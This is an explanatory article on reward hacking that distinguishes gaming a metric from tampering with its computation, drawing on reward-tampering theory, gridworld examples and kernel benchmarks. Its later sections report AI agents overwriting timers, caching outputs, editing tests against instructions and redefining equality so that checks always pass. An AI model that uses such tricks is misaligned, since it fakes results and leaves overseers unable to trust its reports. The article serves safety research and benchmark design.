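# Gaming a metric versus tampering with how it is computed

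## Metrics, optimizers and the steps that produce a score

A metric turns the quality of something into a number, so that people or machines can compare many candidates quickly. An *optimizer* is any process that produces candidates and keeps or reinforces those that score well. Optimizers often produce candidates that get undeserved scores, either by exploiting a mistake in the metric or by changing the process that computes the score.

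An entrant in a contest for fast programs could game the metric or tamper with how it is computed. Suppose the organisers set a task, such as multiplying large tables of numbers. They run every entry on a fixed set of test cases, reject any that gives a wrong answer, and rank the rest by running time. One entrant games the metric by submitting a program that looks up memorised answers to the test cases instead of multiplying. Another tampers with the measurement by submitting an ordinary, slow program with a few extra lines that make the stopwatch report a thousandth of the true time. Both beat the honest entries. The lookup program succeeds because the test cases never change, even though the stopwatch and the answer check work as the organisers built them. New test cases would defeat it but would not stop the second program, for which the organisers need a stopwatch that entries cannot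 alter.

*SOL-ExecBench* (2026) describes a real contest of this kind, with 235 problems, in which entrants speed up *kernels*, small programs that run on graphics chips. Some entries written by AI agents used cheats similar to the two above. Some stored the result they computed during the correctness check and returned it during the timed runs. Others overwrote the function that calculates the elapsed time. *CANN Bench* (2026), a similar contest for Ascend chips, also lists stored outputs and tampering with the timer as distinct exploits.

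### From running a candidate to acting on its score

The *scorer* is the rule, program, trained model or person that turns a candidate's behaviour into a number. The *scoring process* is the whole chain from running a candidate to recording its score, including sensors, reference data, code and storage. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) use much the same idea in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. Their "reward process" contains a function that computes the reward, a mechanism that gathers the data for it, and sometimes a way for the user to update the function.

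The first step in producing a score is running the candidate. In SOL-ExecBench, the judging program compiles each submission and runs it in its own process, with a 300-second limit, so that one submission cannot affect the next. If every run uses the same inputs, a candidate can reuse work from one run in all the others, and both the lookup table and the stored result depend on this. Where a candidate runs determines what it can change, and one that shares memory or files with the judging code may be able to overwrite parts of that code.

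Sensors then record what the candidate did. The contest's sensor is a stopwatch, which measures the time between start and finish. It covers only part of what happens in the machine, so a candidate can do its work in the part that isn't timed. *CUDA-L1* (2025) describes training a language model to write kernels, using a benchmark that timed only the chip's main queue of work. In the developers' first attempt, 82 of 250 programs moved work onto other queues while the timer ran exactly as written, and the overall speedup appeared to be 18-fold. The finished system, trained after the developers had closed this gap and several others, averaged about threefold. A candidate can also change the sensor itself, as the entries that overwrote the elapsed-time function did. Or it can leave the sensor alone and falsify the information that reaches the scorer, as a burglar might hold a photograph in front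 of a security camera. This last method is called *input tampering*, and writers disagree about whether it counts as gaming or tampering.

Next the scorer compares the observations with reference data under a rule. In SOL-ExecBench a trusted reference program supplies the right answers, and an entry passes if its own answers fall within a set tolerance. The tolerance is necessary because computers round numbers, but candidates can misuse it. Some entries did 32-bit problems in 16-bit arithmetic, which is less exact, and converted the result at the end. The benchmark permits this if the answers still meet a tight tolerance, so the organisers partly decide what counts as cheating. A candidate with enough access could instead change the reference answers or the rule. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026), a collection of transcripts in which AI models cheat or play fair, gives the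 example of a model with access to the test file for a number puzzle. The model replaced the checking function with one that always passes.

The process then records a number. SOL-ExecBench computes it from three times: the candidate's measured time ($T_k$), the time of a good existing program ($T_b$), and an estimate of the fastest time the hardware allows ($T_{SOL}$).

$$S = \frac{T_b - T_{SOL}}{(T_k - T_{SOL}) + (T_b - T_{SOL})}$$

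SOL-ExecBench gives a program 0.5 if it matches the speed of the existing one, 1 if it reaches the hardware limit, and 0 if its answer is wrong, however fast it runs. Suppose the limit is 50 milliseconds and the existing program takes 100. An honest entry that takes 75 scores about 0.67. If an entry makes the timer report 25, the formula returns 2, although the scale should stop at 1. An entry can thus misuse the formula by giving it an input its designers ruled out, and SOL-ExecBench sends any time below the limit for inspection. A candidate that can write to the results file can instead tamper with this step by changing the stored score directly.

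Finally, the optimizer acts on the score, and an isolated cheat can become a common one. SOL-ExecBench produced its own comparison programs by running AI agents in rounds and showing each new group the valid solutions from the round before. A cheat that slipped past the checks in one round would have become a starting point for the next. Such a candidate exploits the optimizer's reliance on the score alone. A candidate could also change how the optimizer or the scorer is updated. Everitt and colleagues imagine an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer and works out how to write its own update, with a reward function that always returns the maximum.

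### Proxies and Goodhart's law

A *proxy metric* is a measurable quantity that stands in for something harder to measure. The contest's organisers want programs that are fast on any input, but they measure speed only on the inputs they have. Nearly every metric is a proxy to some degree.

*Goodhart's law* is the observation that proxies tend to fail under pressure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) traces it to the British economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) illustrates it with a cleaning robot. An office normally gets cleaner as the robot uses more bleach, so a designer might reward the robot for using bleach. The robot can then earn reward by pouring bleach down the drain.

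*Embedded Agency* lists four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law. In the *regressional* case, the proxy and the goal correlate only loosely, as when a basketball team drafts players on height alone. In the *extremal* case, strong optimization pushes candidates into a range where the old correlation no longer holds. In the *causal* case, the proxy and the goal share a cause. For example, informative answers tend to be long, but making an answer longer does not make it informative. In the *adversarial* case, as *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes it, the system being optimized actively manipulates the proxy. These mechanisms do not correspond neatly to the two entries in the contest. The lookup program needs no access to the stopwatch, but its author can design it with the test set in mind, which makes it adversarial.

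### Where an optimizer's proposals come from

In *reinforcement learning*, an agent takes actions step by step and receives observations and a number called the *reward*. A training algorithm adjusts the agent to collect more reward over time. Programmers may write the reward rule by hand or train a *reward model* on human judgements to compute the reward.

*Evolutionary search* keeps a population of candidates, makes altered copies of them, scores the copies, and builds the next round from the best. Practitioners call the score *fitness*. A *language-model agent* is a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, that runs in a loop with tools. It can read files, run commands, look at the results and try again. In the contest, it might write an entry, submit it and read the time returned. If the organisers left the judging program's source code readable, the agent might read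 that too.

These methods also differ in how they come up with new candidates. *Blind search* makes random changes to earlier candidates and learns only from the resulting scores. It can alter the stopwatch only by accident, and the alteration survives only if it scores well. *Informed search* bases its proposals on a model of the task or of the scoring process, so it can try for a particular result before any score has favored it.

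Evolutionary search is blind when its mutations are random and informed when a language model writes them. *CUDA-L1* describes systems of the informed kind, in which a language model with fixed weights reads earlier programs and their scores, then writes better ones. Reinforcement learning can be blind or informed. An agent that starts by pressing buttons at random in a video game has little besides the reward to go on, whereas a language model also has what it learned from text about code and timers. Usually, though, the reward only adjusts the language model's weights and never appears in the text it reads. CUDA-L1's developers also put the scores into the prompt so that the model could work out why one program had beaten another. In the same prompt, they forbade the model to store results from earlier runs, which also revealed that storing them might raise the score.

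### How the vocabulary grew

*Wireheading*, the oldest of the terms, comes from brain research. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes into the pleasure centre of rats' brains and gave the rats a button to switch them on. According to Everitt and colleagues, the rats pressed it until they forgot to eat and sleep. The science-fiction writer Larry Niven coined "wirehead" in 1969 for a person with such an implant, and writers on AI borrowed the term for a system that seizes its own reward signal. *Clarifying wireheading terminology*, an online post, lists several things that people now call wireheading, including input tampering and the ordinary exploitation of a badly chosen reward.

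*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* used *reward hacking* as an umbrella term. Its examples include a robot that closes its eyes to avoid seeing messes and an agent that exploits a memory bug in the code of its reward function. The paper lists wireheading, in which an agent tampers with the sensor or circuit that computes its reward, as one of six sources of reward hacking.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes *reward gaming*, in which an agent exploits an unintended loophole to get more reward than it deserves. The paper includes two small test environments for this behavior. In the first, a boat earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the right direction, so it can keep scoring by going back and forth over one tile without ever completing the track. In the second, an agent is supposed to water tomatoes and earns reward for each plant that looks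 watered, but it can step into a bucket that makes every plant look watered. The paper calls this second case "slightly different" but still classifies it as reward gaming.

The term *specification gaming* came into use at about that time. *Specification gaming examples in AI* (Krakovna, 2018) collected cases from reinforcement learning and evolutionary algorithms in which a system met its stated objective without achieving the intended purpose.

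*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, November 2018) divides reward hacking into *reward gaming*, where the agent exploits a misspecified reward function, and *reward tampering*, where it interferes with the process that computes the reward. An agent might tamper with the human feedback that trains the reward model, the observations the model receives, the code that implements it, or the machine register that holds the result. The paper separates the two because gaming calls for a more accurate reward model, while tampering calls for better-protected software and hardware. Its evidence for gaming was stronger. When an agent was trained on Atari games against a frozen reward model, its score according to the model rose while its real game score plummeted. The paper's example of tampering was a bug in *Super Mario World* that lets a player run arbitrary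 code from inside the game, and it acknowledged that such examples were somewhat contrived.

Everitt and colleagues used *reward tampering* only for influence on the reward process itself, excluding gaming. Their category includes falsified inputs, so the tomato bucket, classed as gaming in 2017, counted as tampering by 2019. Others continued to use "specification gaming" and "reward hacking" broadly. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) counts tampering as part of specification gaming. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formally defines "reward hacking", although its title uses "gaming".

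Usage is still inconsistent in 2026. Many writers call everything "reward hacking" and then divide the cases differently. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) separates "tampering", which covers changes to scoring code or to the state it depends on, from "proxy gaming", and so would put the altered stopwatch under tampering. Quan and colleagues list "metric or timing manipulation" under "evaluation gaming" and keep "reward tampering" for rewritten reward code. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) reports "environmental hacking" as a common name for interference with the checker, and contrasts it with outputs that merely satisfy the checker. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) instead distinguishes reward hacking during training from specification gaming after deployment.

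From here on, *gaming* means getting an undeserved score from a scorer that runs unaltered, by giving it an input that it scores incorrectly. *Tampering* means getting an undeserved score by changing the scorer, its data or its execution. *Reward hacking* covers both.

### The asymmetry claim

The idea that knowledge of the scorer matters is about as old as the umbrella term. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* proposed "adversarial blinding", a training technique that would keep an agent from understanding how its reward is generated, making the reward harder to hack. In 2022 *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* left out adversarial manipulation of the proxy, reasoning that the models it studied were too weak for it, and warned that its results might not hold for stronger models. Neither paper tested whether an optimizer's search method determines which kind of cheating it finds.

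The *asymmetry claim* holds that blind search games metrics but rarely tampers with them, because random changes seldom alter the steps that produce the score in a way that raises it. It also holds that informed search can aim directly at tampering.

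## Two ways to get an undeserved score, defined exactly

The phrase "changing the scorer" is easy to apply to a stopwatch but harder to apply in general. Everitt and colleagues provide notation that makes it exact for reinforcement learning. They start from a *Markov decision process*, the standard mathematical model of an agent that acts over time. At each time step $t$, the world is in a state $S_t$ and the agent picks an action $A_t$. A transition rule gives the probability of each possible next state based only on the current state and action. Each state also has a reward.

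The textbook model has a single reward function that never changes. Everitt and colleagues use two, the one the designer wants and the one the designer has actually built. Let $R(S;\Theta)$ be the reward that a function with parameters $\Theta$ gives to state $S$. The parameters are whatever determines how the function scores, such as the weights of a reward model or a table of reference answers. The agent's *observed reward* and the *intended reward* are then

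$$R_t = R(S_t;\Theta_t) \qquad\text{and}\qquad R^*_t = R(S_t;\Theta_*).$$

The intended parameters $\Theta_*$ stay fixed, though the designer may be unable to write them down. The implemented parameters $\Theta_t$ carry a time index for a reason that *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) gives: some physical system computes the reward, and that system is a part of the world that can change. A second transition rule describes how it changes:

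$$P(\Theta_{t+1} \mid \Theta_t, \Theta_*, S_t, A_t).$$

The agent's action $A_t$ appears in this rule, so the agent may be able to affect its own reward function. The intended parameters appear too, because a user who knows what she wants may correct the function along the way. A change in $\Theta$ does not prove that the agent cheated, because a designer who retrains a reward model also changes $\Theta$.

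Everitt and colleagues distinguish the two kinds of change by listing the conditions under which the designer expects the implemented function to match the intended one, immediately or eventually. Typically the designer assumes that the agent will not edit the function's source code or interfere with the feedback that trains it. Formally, the conditions are a set of permitted state-action combinations. An agent *tampers* with the reward function if it influences $\Theta$ by making one of these conditions fail.

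Everitt and colleagues leave gaming out of their formal model, but we can define it in their notation. An agent *games* the reward function if it reaches a state where $R(S_t;\Theta_t)$ is higher than $R(S_t;\Theta_*)$ while all the designer's conditions still hold. The boat that moves back and forth over one arrow tile is gaming, because its reward rule stays as the designer wrote it. The organisers relied on entries not changing the elapsed-time function, so the kernel that overwrites it is tampering.

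An agent can tamper in this sense without altering anything. If the designer was counting on a correction to $\Theta$ and the agent prevents it, the agent has influenced $\Theta$ by keeping it unchanged.

The model applies most directly when the agent acts in the same environment that computes its reward, as in the kernel contest, where the entries run on the machine that times them.

### Two paths from an action to the reward

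A *causal influence diagram* shows which quantities can affect which others. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the rewards it maximizes, and circles for everything else. Solid arrows represent causal influence, and dotted arrows into a decision show what information the agent has when it makes that decision.

When the agent can modify its reward function, the diagram has two short paths from the first action to the next reward:

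$$A_1 \to S_2 \to R_2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to R_2.$$

The first path runs through the state: the agent changes something in the world, and the unaltered reward function gives it a higher reward. Honest work and gaming both take this path, so the diagram alone cannot distinguish them. The second path runs through the reward function, which the agent changes so that the same state earns more reward. Both paths also continue to later rewards, so one change to $\Theta$ can keep increasing reward for the rest of the episode. Users usually care about the state of the world and hardly ever about the parameters themselves, so a designer would like the agent to take only the first path.

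Everitt and colleagues use the diagrams to look for *instrumental goals*. An agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and doing so would increase its observed reward. A path through $\Theta_2$ shows only that such a goal may exist. The arrow from $A_1$ to $\Theta_2$ means that the action may affect the parameters, but their probabilities might be the same for every action. The agent would also gain nothing by changing the parameters if the reward function already gave the maximum reward in every state. A missing path rules the incentive out, and Everitt and colleagues design agents whose diagrams lack the path through the reward function.

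The diagram also doesn't show which agents would find the second path. Everitt and colleagues expect it to matter mainly for systems capable enough to use it. They decline to say whether that requires advanced causal reasoning, citing the philosopher Daniel Dennett's remark that "competence often precedes comprehension". Their formalism therefore neither supports nor undermines the asymmetry claim, since it describes what an optimizer could gain by tampering, however it searches.

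### Rocks and diamonds

The running example of Everitt and colleagues is a *gridworld*, a small board on which an agent moves one cell at a time. The board holds rocks and diamonds, which the agent pushes by walking into them. Its task is to bring diamonds, and no rocks, to a goal area. At each time step it receives

$$R_t = \Theta_{\text{diamond},t}\cdot(\text{diamonds in goal area}) + \Theta_{\text{rock},t}\cdot(\text{rocks in goal area}).$$

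The intended parameters are $+1$ for diamonds and $-1$ for rocks. However, two floor tiles store the parameters, and each parameter switches between $-1$ and $+1$ when the agent walks on its tile.

A playable version was added to the gridworld collection of Leike and colleagues in 2019. Its larger map has one diamond, three rocks and four goal cells, and both parameters start at their intended values. The program also keeps a count of the intended reward, which the agent never sees. The table gives both rewards per time step, with the diamond parameter at $+1$ throughout.

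| In the goal area | Rock parameter | Observed reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Diamond and three rocks | −1 | −2 | −2 |
| Diamond | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| Diamond and three rocks | +1 | 4 | −2 |

With the original parameters, the agent does best by bringing only the diamond into the goal area, for a reward of 1. If it sets the rock parameter to $+1$, it can bring in everything and collect 4, although the intended reward is then $-2$. The agent has to both flip the parameter and push in the rocks to increase its reward, because flipping the parameter adds nothing while only the diamond is in the goal area, and pushing in the rocks without flipping it lowers the reward by 3 points per step.

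The smaller map has one diamond, one rock and two goal cells. An honest agent can push the diamond into the goal area on its first move and then earn 1 per step, or about 100 over a 100-step episode. A tampering agent can start the same way, then walk to the rock tile, flip it and push in the rock, all within six moves. From then on it earns 2 per step and finishes with about 190. Its intended total is about 5, because the rock cancels the diamond's value once both are in the goal area.

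The version in the paper adds a human user, who stands on a tile. The parameters initially reward rocks instead of diamonds, and the user corrects them if the agent passes her. The designer's conditions are that the agent does not walk around the user and does not step on the parameter tiles. Suppose that this board also holds one diamond and three rocks, with room for all of them in the goal area. An agent that passes the user and delivers the diamond earns 1 per step, as intended. An agent that walks around her and delivers the three rocks earns 3 per step, but the intended reward is $-3$. The highest observed reward is again 4, which the agent gets by setting both parameters to $+1$ and delivering everything. Everitt and colleagues conclude that an optimal reward-maximizing agent does this.

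The agent that walks around the user has tampered, even though it never touches a parameter tile, because the designer was relying on the user to correct the parameters. On a board with no user, an agent that delivered rocks under the same wrong parameters would only be gaming. The final states and rewards would be identical, but only the first agent avoided a correction that the designer had arranged.

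### Rewriting the function, misleading its teacher, falsifying its input

The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) distinguishes rewriting the reward function's code from *feedback tampering* (influencing the people who train the function) and from input tampering.

In the gridworld, stepping on a parameter tile represents rewriting the code, and walking around the user represents feedback tampering. Outside the gridworld, feedback tampering may not require access to software, since an agent can influence people through the actions it is supposed to take. Everitt and colleagues mention the hypothesis that social media algorithms affect their users' moods to produce more "likes". They would count this as tampering by systems already in use if the hypothesis is true and the intended task is to serve useful content.

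Input tampering requires one more variable. So far the reward function has taken the state itself as input, but a real one receives only sensor readings. Let the observation be $O_t = O(S_t;\Theta^O_t)$, where $\Theta^O_t$ describes how the relevant facts about the world translate into the function's input. The diagram now contains a path $A_1 \to \Theta^O_2 \to O_2 \to R_2$, through which an action can affect the reward without changing the reward function's own parameters.

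Some variation in $\Theta^O_t$ is harmless. If a robot carries the camera that feeds its reward function, the view changes whenever the robot turns its head. Everitt and colleagues therefore say that an agent tampers with the input if it pushes the relationship between facts and observations "beyond its intended range of variation". The relationship has to concern the facts that matter for the task. If someone holds a photograph in front of the lens, the camera still accurately records whatever is in front of it, but the photograph breaks the link between the diamonds in the room and the diamonds in the camera's picture.

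In another version of the gridworld, the agent observes only four tiles near it, and the reward is computed from those same observations. By visiting a special tile, the agent can add a fake diamond to this view, like taping a picture to its own camera. It gets the most reward by covering all four tiles with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area.

The tomato garden of Leike and colleagues has the same structure. Each plant has a 3 percent chance of drying out at every time step, so an honest agent has to keep walking around to water them. An agent in the bucket receives the maximum reward without watering anything. A hidden performance function counts the plants that are actually watered. Leike and colleagues ask how the agent could know whether it has only altered its own view or has found an ingenious solution, such as a sprinkler that waters every plant at once. The observed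 reward would be the same in both cases.

#### The delusion box

An older and more abstract model gives the agent complete control over its input. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), place a *delusion box* between the agent and the world. The box is a function $d$ that turns each observation from the world, $o^e_t$, into the observation the agent receives:

$$o_t = d(o^e_t).$$

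At first the box passes everything through unchanged. But each of the agent's actions has two parts, an ordinary action in the world and a new program for the box, so the agent can choose what it will see.

Ring and Orseau work out what several idealised agents would do with the box. Their reinforcement-learning agent receives its reward, a number between 0 and 1, as part of each observation. It can therefore program the box to replace the reward with a constant 1. Suppose the agent gives probability $P$ to the existence of a working box, and expects an average reward of $\bar r$ per step if it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least $P\cdot 1$. Leaving it alone is worth at most $P\bar r + (1-P)\cdot 1$, where the last term generously assumes perfect reward in a world without a box. The first quantity exceeds the second when

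$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

An agent that averages 0.5 from honest work will switch to the box by the time it is two-thirds sure the box exists. If honest work brings 0.9, it may wait until it is about 91 percent sure. The agent only needs a sufficiently confident belief about how its inputs work, so it can switch without first trying the box and seeing its reward go up. This makes it an extreme case of informed search. The theoretical agent is also far more powerful than any real one, since Ring and Orseau do not assume that a computer could run it.

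Their *goal-seeking* agent gets no reward signal from outside. Its own utility function returns 1 when its observations show that the agent has achieved its goal. This agent also uses the box whenever faking those observations is quicker than reaching the goal in the world. The reinforcement-learning agent uses the box to overwrite its reward, whereas the goal-seeking agent uses it to falsify the input to an intact scorer. The first agent can change the reward and still see everything else, but the second has to replace its view of the world, so it can no longer see what is actually happening.

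Everitt and colleagues note a similar drawback for agents that share their observations with the reward function. A robot with fake diamonds taped over its camera cannot see where it is going, which partly discourages it from using them. If the agent and the reward function have separate sensors, the agent has a stronger incentive to cheat, because it can fool the reward function's sensors while its own still work.

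Everitt and colleagues study input tampering as a kind of reward tampering, but they also call it "a specific variety of gaming". Both descriptions fit their definitions. The function runs as written but scores its input wrongly, as in gaming, and the agent has broken a relationship the designer relied on, as in tampering.

### Why an ordinary Markov decision process cannot tell them apart

Any tampering problem can be rewritten so that the tampering disappears. Combine the state and the parameters into one larger state, $\bar S_t = (S_t, \Theta_t)$, and define a new reward function by

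$$\bar R(\bar S_t) = R(S_t;\Theta_t).$$

The agent cannot change $\bar R$, which is a fixed rule that assigns a number to each combined state. The result is an ordinary Markov decision process.

In the rocks-and-diamonds program, the rock tile is red when its value is $-1$ and grey when it is $+1$. After the rewriting, a rock in the goal area subtracts a point while the tile is red and adds a point while it is grey. Someone who saw only this rule could take the tile for a video game power-up and regard stepping on it as good play. Nothing in the list of states, actions, probabilities and rewards identifies the tile as part of the scorer.

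Everitt and colleagues therefore write that tampering with the reward function "cannot be determined in a standard MDP" (Markov decision process). Someone must also specify which part of the world is the reward function and which conditions the designer relies on. The same is true of the kernel contest. The function that calculates the elapsed time is stored in the computer's memory like any other code, and overwriting it counts as tampering because the organisers treat it as their timer.

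An earlier model dispenses with the distinction altogether. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, give each state $s$ a true reward $\dot R(s)$ and a corruption function $C_s$, which turns the true reward into the one the agent observes:

$$\hat R(s) = C_s(\dot R(s)).$$

They use this model to describe the boat that circles for points, an agent that hijacks its reward channel, and a household robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. In each case, some states have an observed reward well above the true one. The model does not represent whether the cause is a bad rule, a faulty sensor or the agent itself.

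The 2017 paper also proves that an agent cannot learn from rewards alone which states are corrupt. For any true reward function with values between 0 and 1, we can define a flipped version, $\dot R^-(s) = 1 - \dot R(s)$, and a corruption function that undoes the flip, $C^-_s(x) = C_s(1-x)$. The observed rewards stay the same, but the best states become the worst. If the robot in the shower considers every combination possible, it cannot tell whether the shower's reward is false or the reward for baking cakes is. An agent's *regret* is the amount of true reward it loses compared with an optimal agent that knows which world it is in. In the worst case, every agent's regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent. An agent can do better only with outside information, such as a set of states that its designers have certified as safe.

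The mathematics therefore does not determine where the line between gaming and tampering falls, and two designers could draw it in different places on the same board. The line is still not arbitrary, because a designer who protects a set of files or a sensor makes a definite assumption about them, and whether an agent broke that assumption is a matter of fact.

### A guarantee that assumes a fixed scorer

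The best-known formal definition of reward hacking takes the scorer as given. Skalse and colleagues, who proposed it, ask when it is safe to optimize a proxy. They compare *policies*, rules that tell an agent how to act in each state. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ under the true reward function and $J_2(\pi)$ its expected total under the proxy. The pair of functions is *hackable* if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

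$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \qquad\text{and}\qquad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

In words, one policy scores higher on the proxy and the other scores higher on the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is *unhackable*, and switching to a policy with a higher proxy score cannot lower the true reward.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the robot simply chooses which rooms to clean, a proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because it never ranks a worse choice above a better one. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, which the owner would prefer. A proxy that ignores differences in value between rooms may also be hackable or unhackable. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives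 1 for each is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable, because it ranks the attic and bedroom together (really worth 2.5) above the kitchen alone (really worth 3).

These safe cases depend on the robot making all-or-nothing choices. Suppose it can also act at random, and the proxy again rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom. One policy cleans the attic with probability one half and does nothing else, so it scores 0.5 on both the proxy and the true reward. Another always cleans the kitchen, scoring 0 on the proxy but 1 on the true reward. The proxy ranks the first policy higher, although the owner prefers the second.

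Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. If the agent may use any policy, including random ones, an unhackable proxy must either be trivial, giving every policy the same value, or rank all policies exactly as the true reward does. (The true reward could also be the trivial one, but then there is nothing to optimize.)

The argument is simplest for an agent that can pick a policy at random at the start and then follow it throughout. If the proxy is unhackable, some policy is best on both measures and some policy is worst on both. Mixing these two in different proportions produces every value in between. Any other policy $\pi$ therefore has the same true reward as a mixture with some proportion $\alpha$ of the best policy, and the same proxy reward as a mixture with some proportion $\beta$. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ, the mixture halfway between them scores above $\pi$ on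 one measure and below it on the other, so the pair is hackable. Hence $\alpha$ and $\beta$ must be equal for every policy, and the two measures give the same ranking.

The result still holds if the agent uses only nearly optimal policies, or only nearly deterministic ones. It fails for any finite set of policies in which at least two lead to different behavior. For any such set, there is an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward.

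Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict". It counts a proxy as hackable even if the proxy undervalues only policies that an optimizer would never find. As an example, they say an agent learning to wash dishes is unlikely to solve climate change. They also say that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw and colleagues, 2024) gives a later, looser definition, which starts with a proxy that correlates with the true reward in the situations a reference policy encounters. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates it, such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximizes it earns less true reward than the reference policy.

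Both definitions compare two reward functions that stay the same whatever the agent does, so they don't cover changes in $\Theta$. In the larger rocks-and-diamonds map, for example, the reward function starts with exactly the intended parameters. While those parameters stay fixed, the proxy is identical to the true reward, so it is unhackable. But an agent that changes them by stepping on the rock tile raises its observed reward from 1 to 4 and lowers the intended reward from 1 to $-2$. Starting with a perfect scorer therefore doesn't prevent tampering. The theorem also applies to a scorer that no agent can tamper with, so such a scorer may still be easy to game.

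Skalse and colleagues mention tampering as a special case of reward hacking. They call the line between tampering and gaming "somewhat imprecise", because a reward function could in principle forbid all tampering if the state recorded its effects. The combined state $\bar S_t$ from the previous section does record them, so their definition covers the rock tile. The policy that flips the tile scores higher under the observed reward, while the honest policy scores higher under the intended reward, so the pair of rewards is hackable. But the definition then doesn't distinguish a misjudged state from a rewritten scorer.

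A rule against tampering also has to stay in force after the agent tampers. Everitt and colleagues point out that the original reward function cannot penalize the agent once the agent has replaced it. A designer could make the gridworld's reward function subtract a thousand points whenever the agent steps on a parameter tile. This would work if the tiles controlled only the values of rocks and diamonds, but if they also controlled the penalty, the agent could switch it off with the same step.

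## Hard cases between gaming and tampering

Designers seldom write down all the conditions they rely on, so people often have to classify an exploit after it has happened. Three tests help them do this. The tests agree on simple cases, and their disagreements help explain why other cases are hard.

The *rescoring* test runs a record of the candidate's output values through an intact copy of the scorer, stored where the candidate can't reach it. If the copy gives the same score, the flaw was already in the scorer, which suggests gaming. If it gives a lower score, something probably interfered with the original. Output values don't include running time, so in a timed contest the copy also has to time the same run by the same method.

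For the *spillover* test, the organisers check whether the exploit changed other programs' scores. Memorised answers help only the program that contains them, whereas damage to a shared stopwatch may make every later program appear faster. The organisers have to compare raw scores rather than ranks, because any successful cheat pushes other programs down the ranking.

The *repair* test is based on what would remove the fault. A fault that needs only a better rule suggests gaming, while one that requires isolating the scorer suggests tampering.

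| Exploit | Does an intact copy still award the score? | Do other scores change? | What removes the fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised test answers | Yes | No | New test cases |
| Altered timer | No | Only if entries share the timer | Isolating the timer |
| Work hidden from an honest timer | Yes | No | Timing all the work |
| Object that redefines equality | Not from its numbers alone | Only if it changes a shared operation | A stricter rule about outputs |
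| Text addressed to a language-model judge | Yes | Only if the judge reads entries together | A better judge |
| Copied answer key | Yes | No | Hiding the key |
| Covered sensor | Yes from the picture, no from the room | Only if others share the sensor | A better rule or a protected sensor |

### Memorised answers and timers

Memorised answers count as gaming on all three tests, and an altered timer fails both the rescoring and repair tests. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) ran what amounts to a repair test, giving language-model agents programming tasks whose tests contradicted the written instructions, so an agent could pass only by cheating. In one task the correct answer was 2, but the altered test required 3.

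The agents cheated in four ways. Some edited the tests, although the prompt forbade it. Others wrote code that recognised the tested input and returned the value the test required. Others counted how often a function had run so that it could give two different answers to the same question. A few returned objects that redefined equality. When Zhong and colleagues made the test files read-only, agents could no longer gain anything by editing them, but they still recognised inputs and redefined equality. Hiding the tests cut successful cheating almost to zero, but the agents then did worse on the original, solvable tasks.

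A model can change its method on the same tasks. In *The Memory Trap* (2026), an experiment that uses *ImpossibleBench*'s categories, some agents had notes in memory. Claude Opus 4.8 edited the tests in 68 percent of all sessions with the notes, compared with 21 percent without them.

Spillover is a weaker guide than the other two tests. *SOL-ExecBench* keeps its entries separate, so an altered timer disappears along with the entry that altered it. That entry has tampered even though other scores stay the same. A change in other candidates' scores is good evidence of tampering, but the lack of a change may only mean that the organisers contained the damage. SOL-ExecBench also checks before and after each run that its timing functions are still at the same memory addresses. This check works only if the entry can't alter it too.

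An entry can get a falsely short time without altering the timer, as the *CUDA-L1* programs did by running work on queues that the timer didn't cover. An intact copy of the timer would have given the same wrong result, and the developers fixed the problem by changing the timing rule to wait for every queue to finish before recording the end. A stopwatch outside the machine would also have exposed these programs, but it would have been a different scorer with a different rule. In one of SOL-ExecBench's cases, a first pass did the calculation and left the right answer in place, which satisfied the correctness check, and the timed repetitions then did no work.

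METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025) describes an exploit with almost the same effect. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked OpenAI's model o3 to write a fast kernel, and part of o3's solution disabled the command that makes the timer wait for the chip to finish. As with the CUDA-L1 programs, the timer could then stop too early. Those programs gamed the metric by moving their own work, but o3 tampered with the measurement by changing a step that the timer depended on.

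### An object that equals everything

In another METR task, a checker compared o3's output with the correct table of numbers. o3 returned a small object with the right shape and type instead of calculating the table. It had redefined equality for this object so that every comparison reported a match. The object needed memory for only one number and took almost no time to produce.

This trick relies on a normal feature of programming languages, which lets programmers define what "equal" means for a new kind of object, for example so that 1/2 and 2/4 count as the same fraction. When the checker compared the two tables, the language used code that o3 had written to determine whether they were equal.

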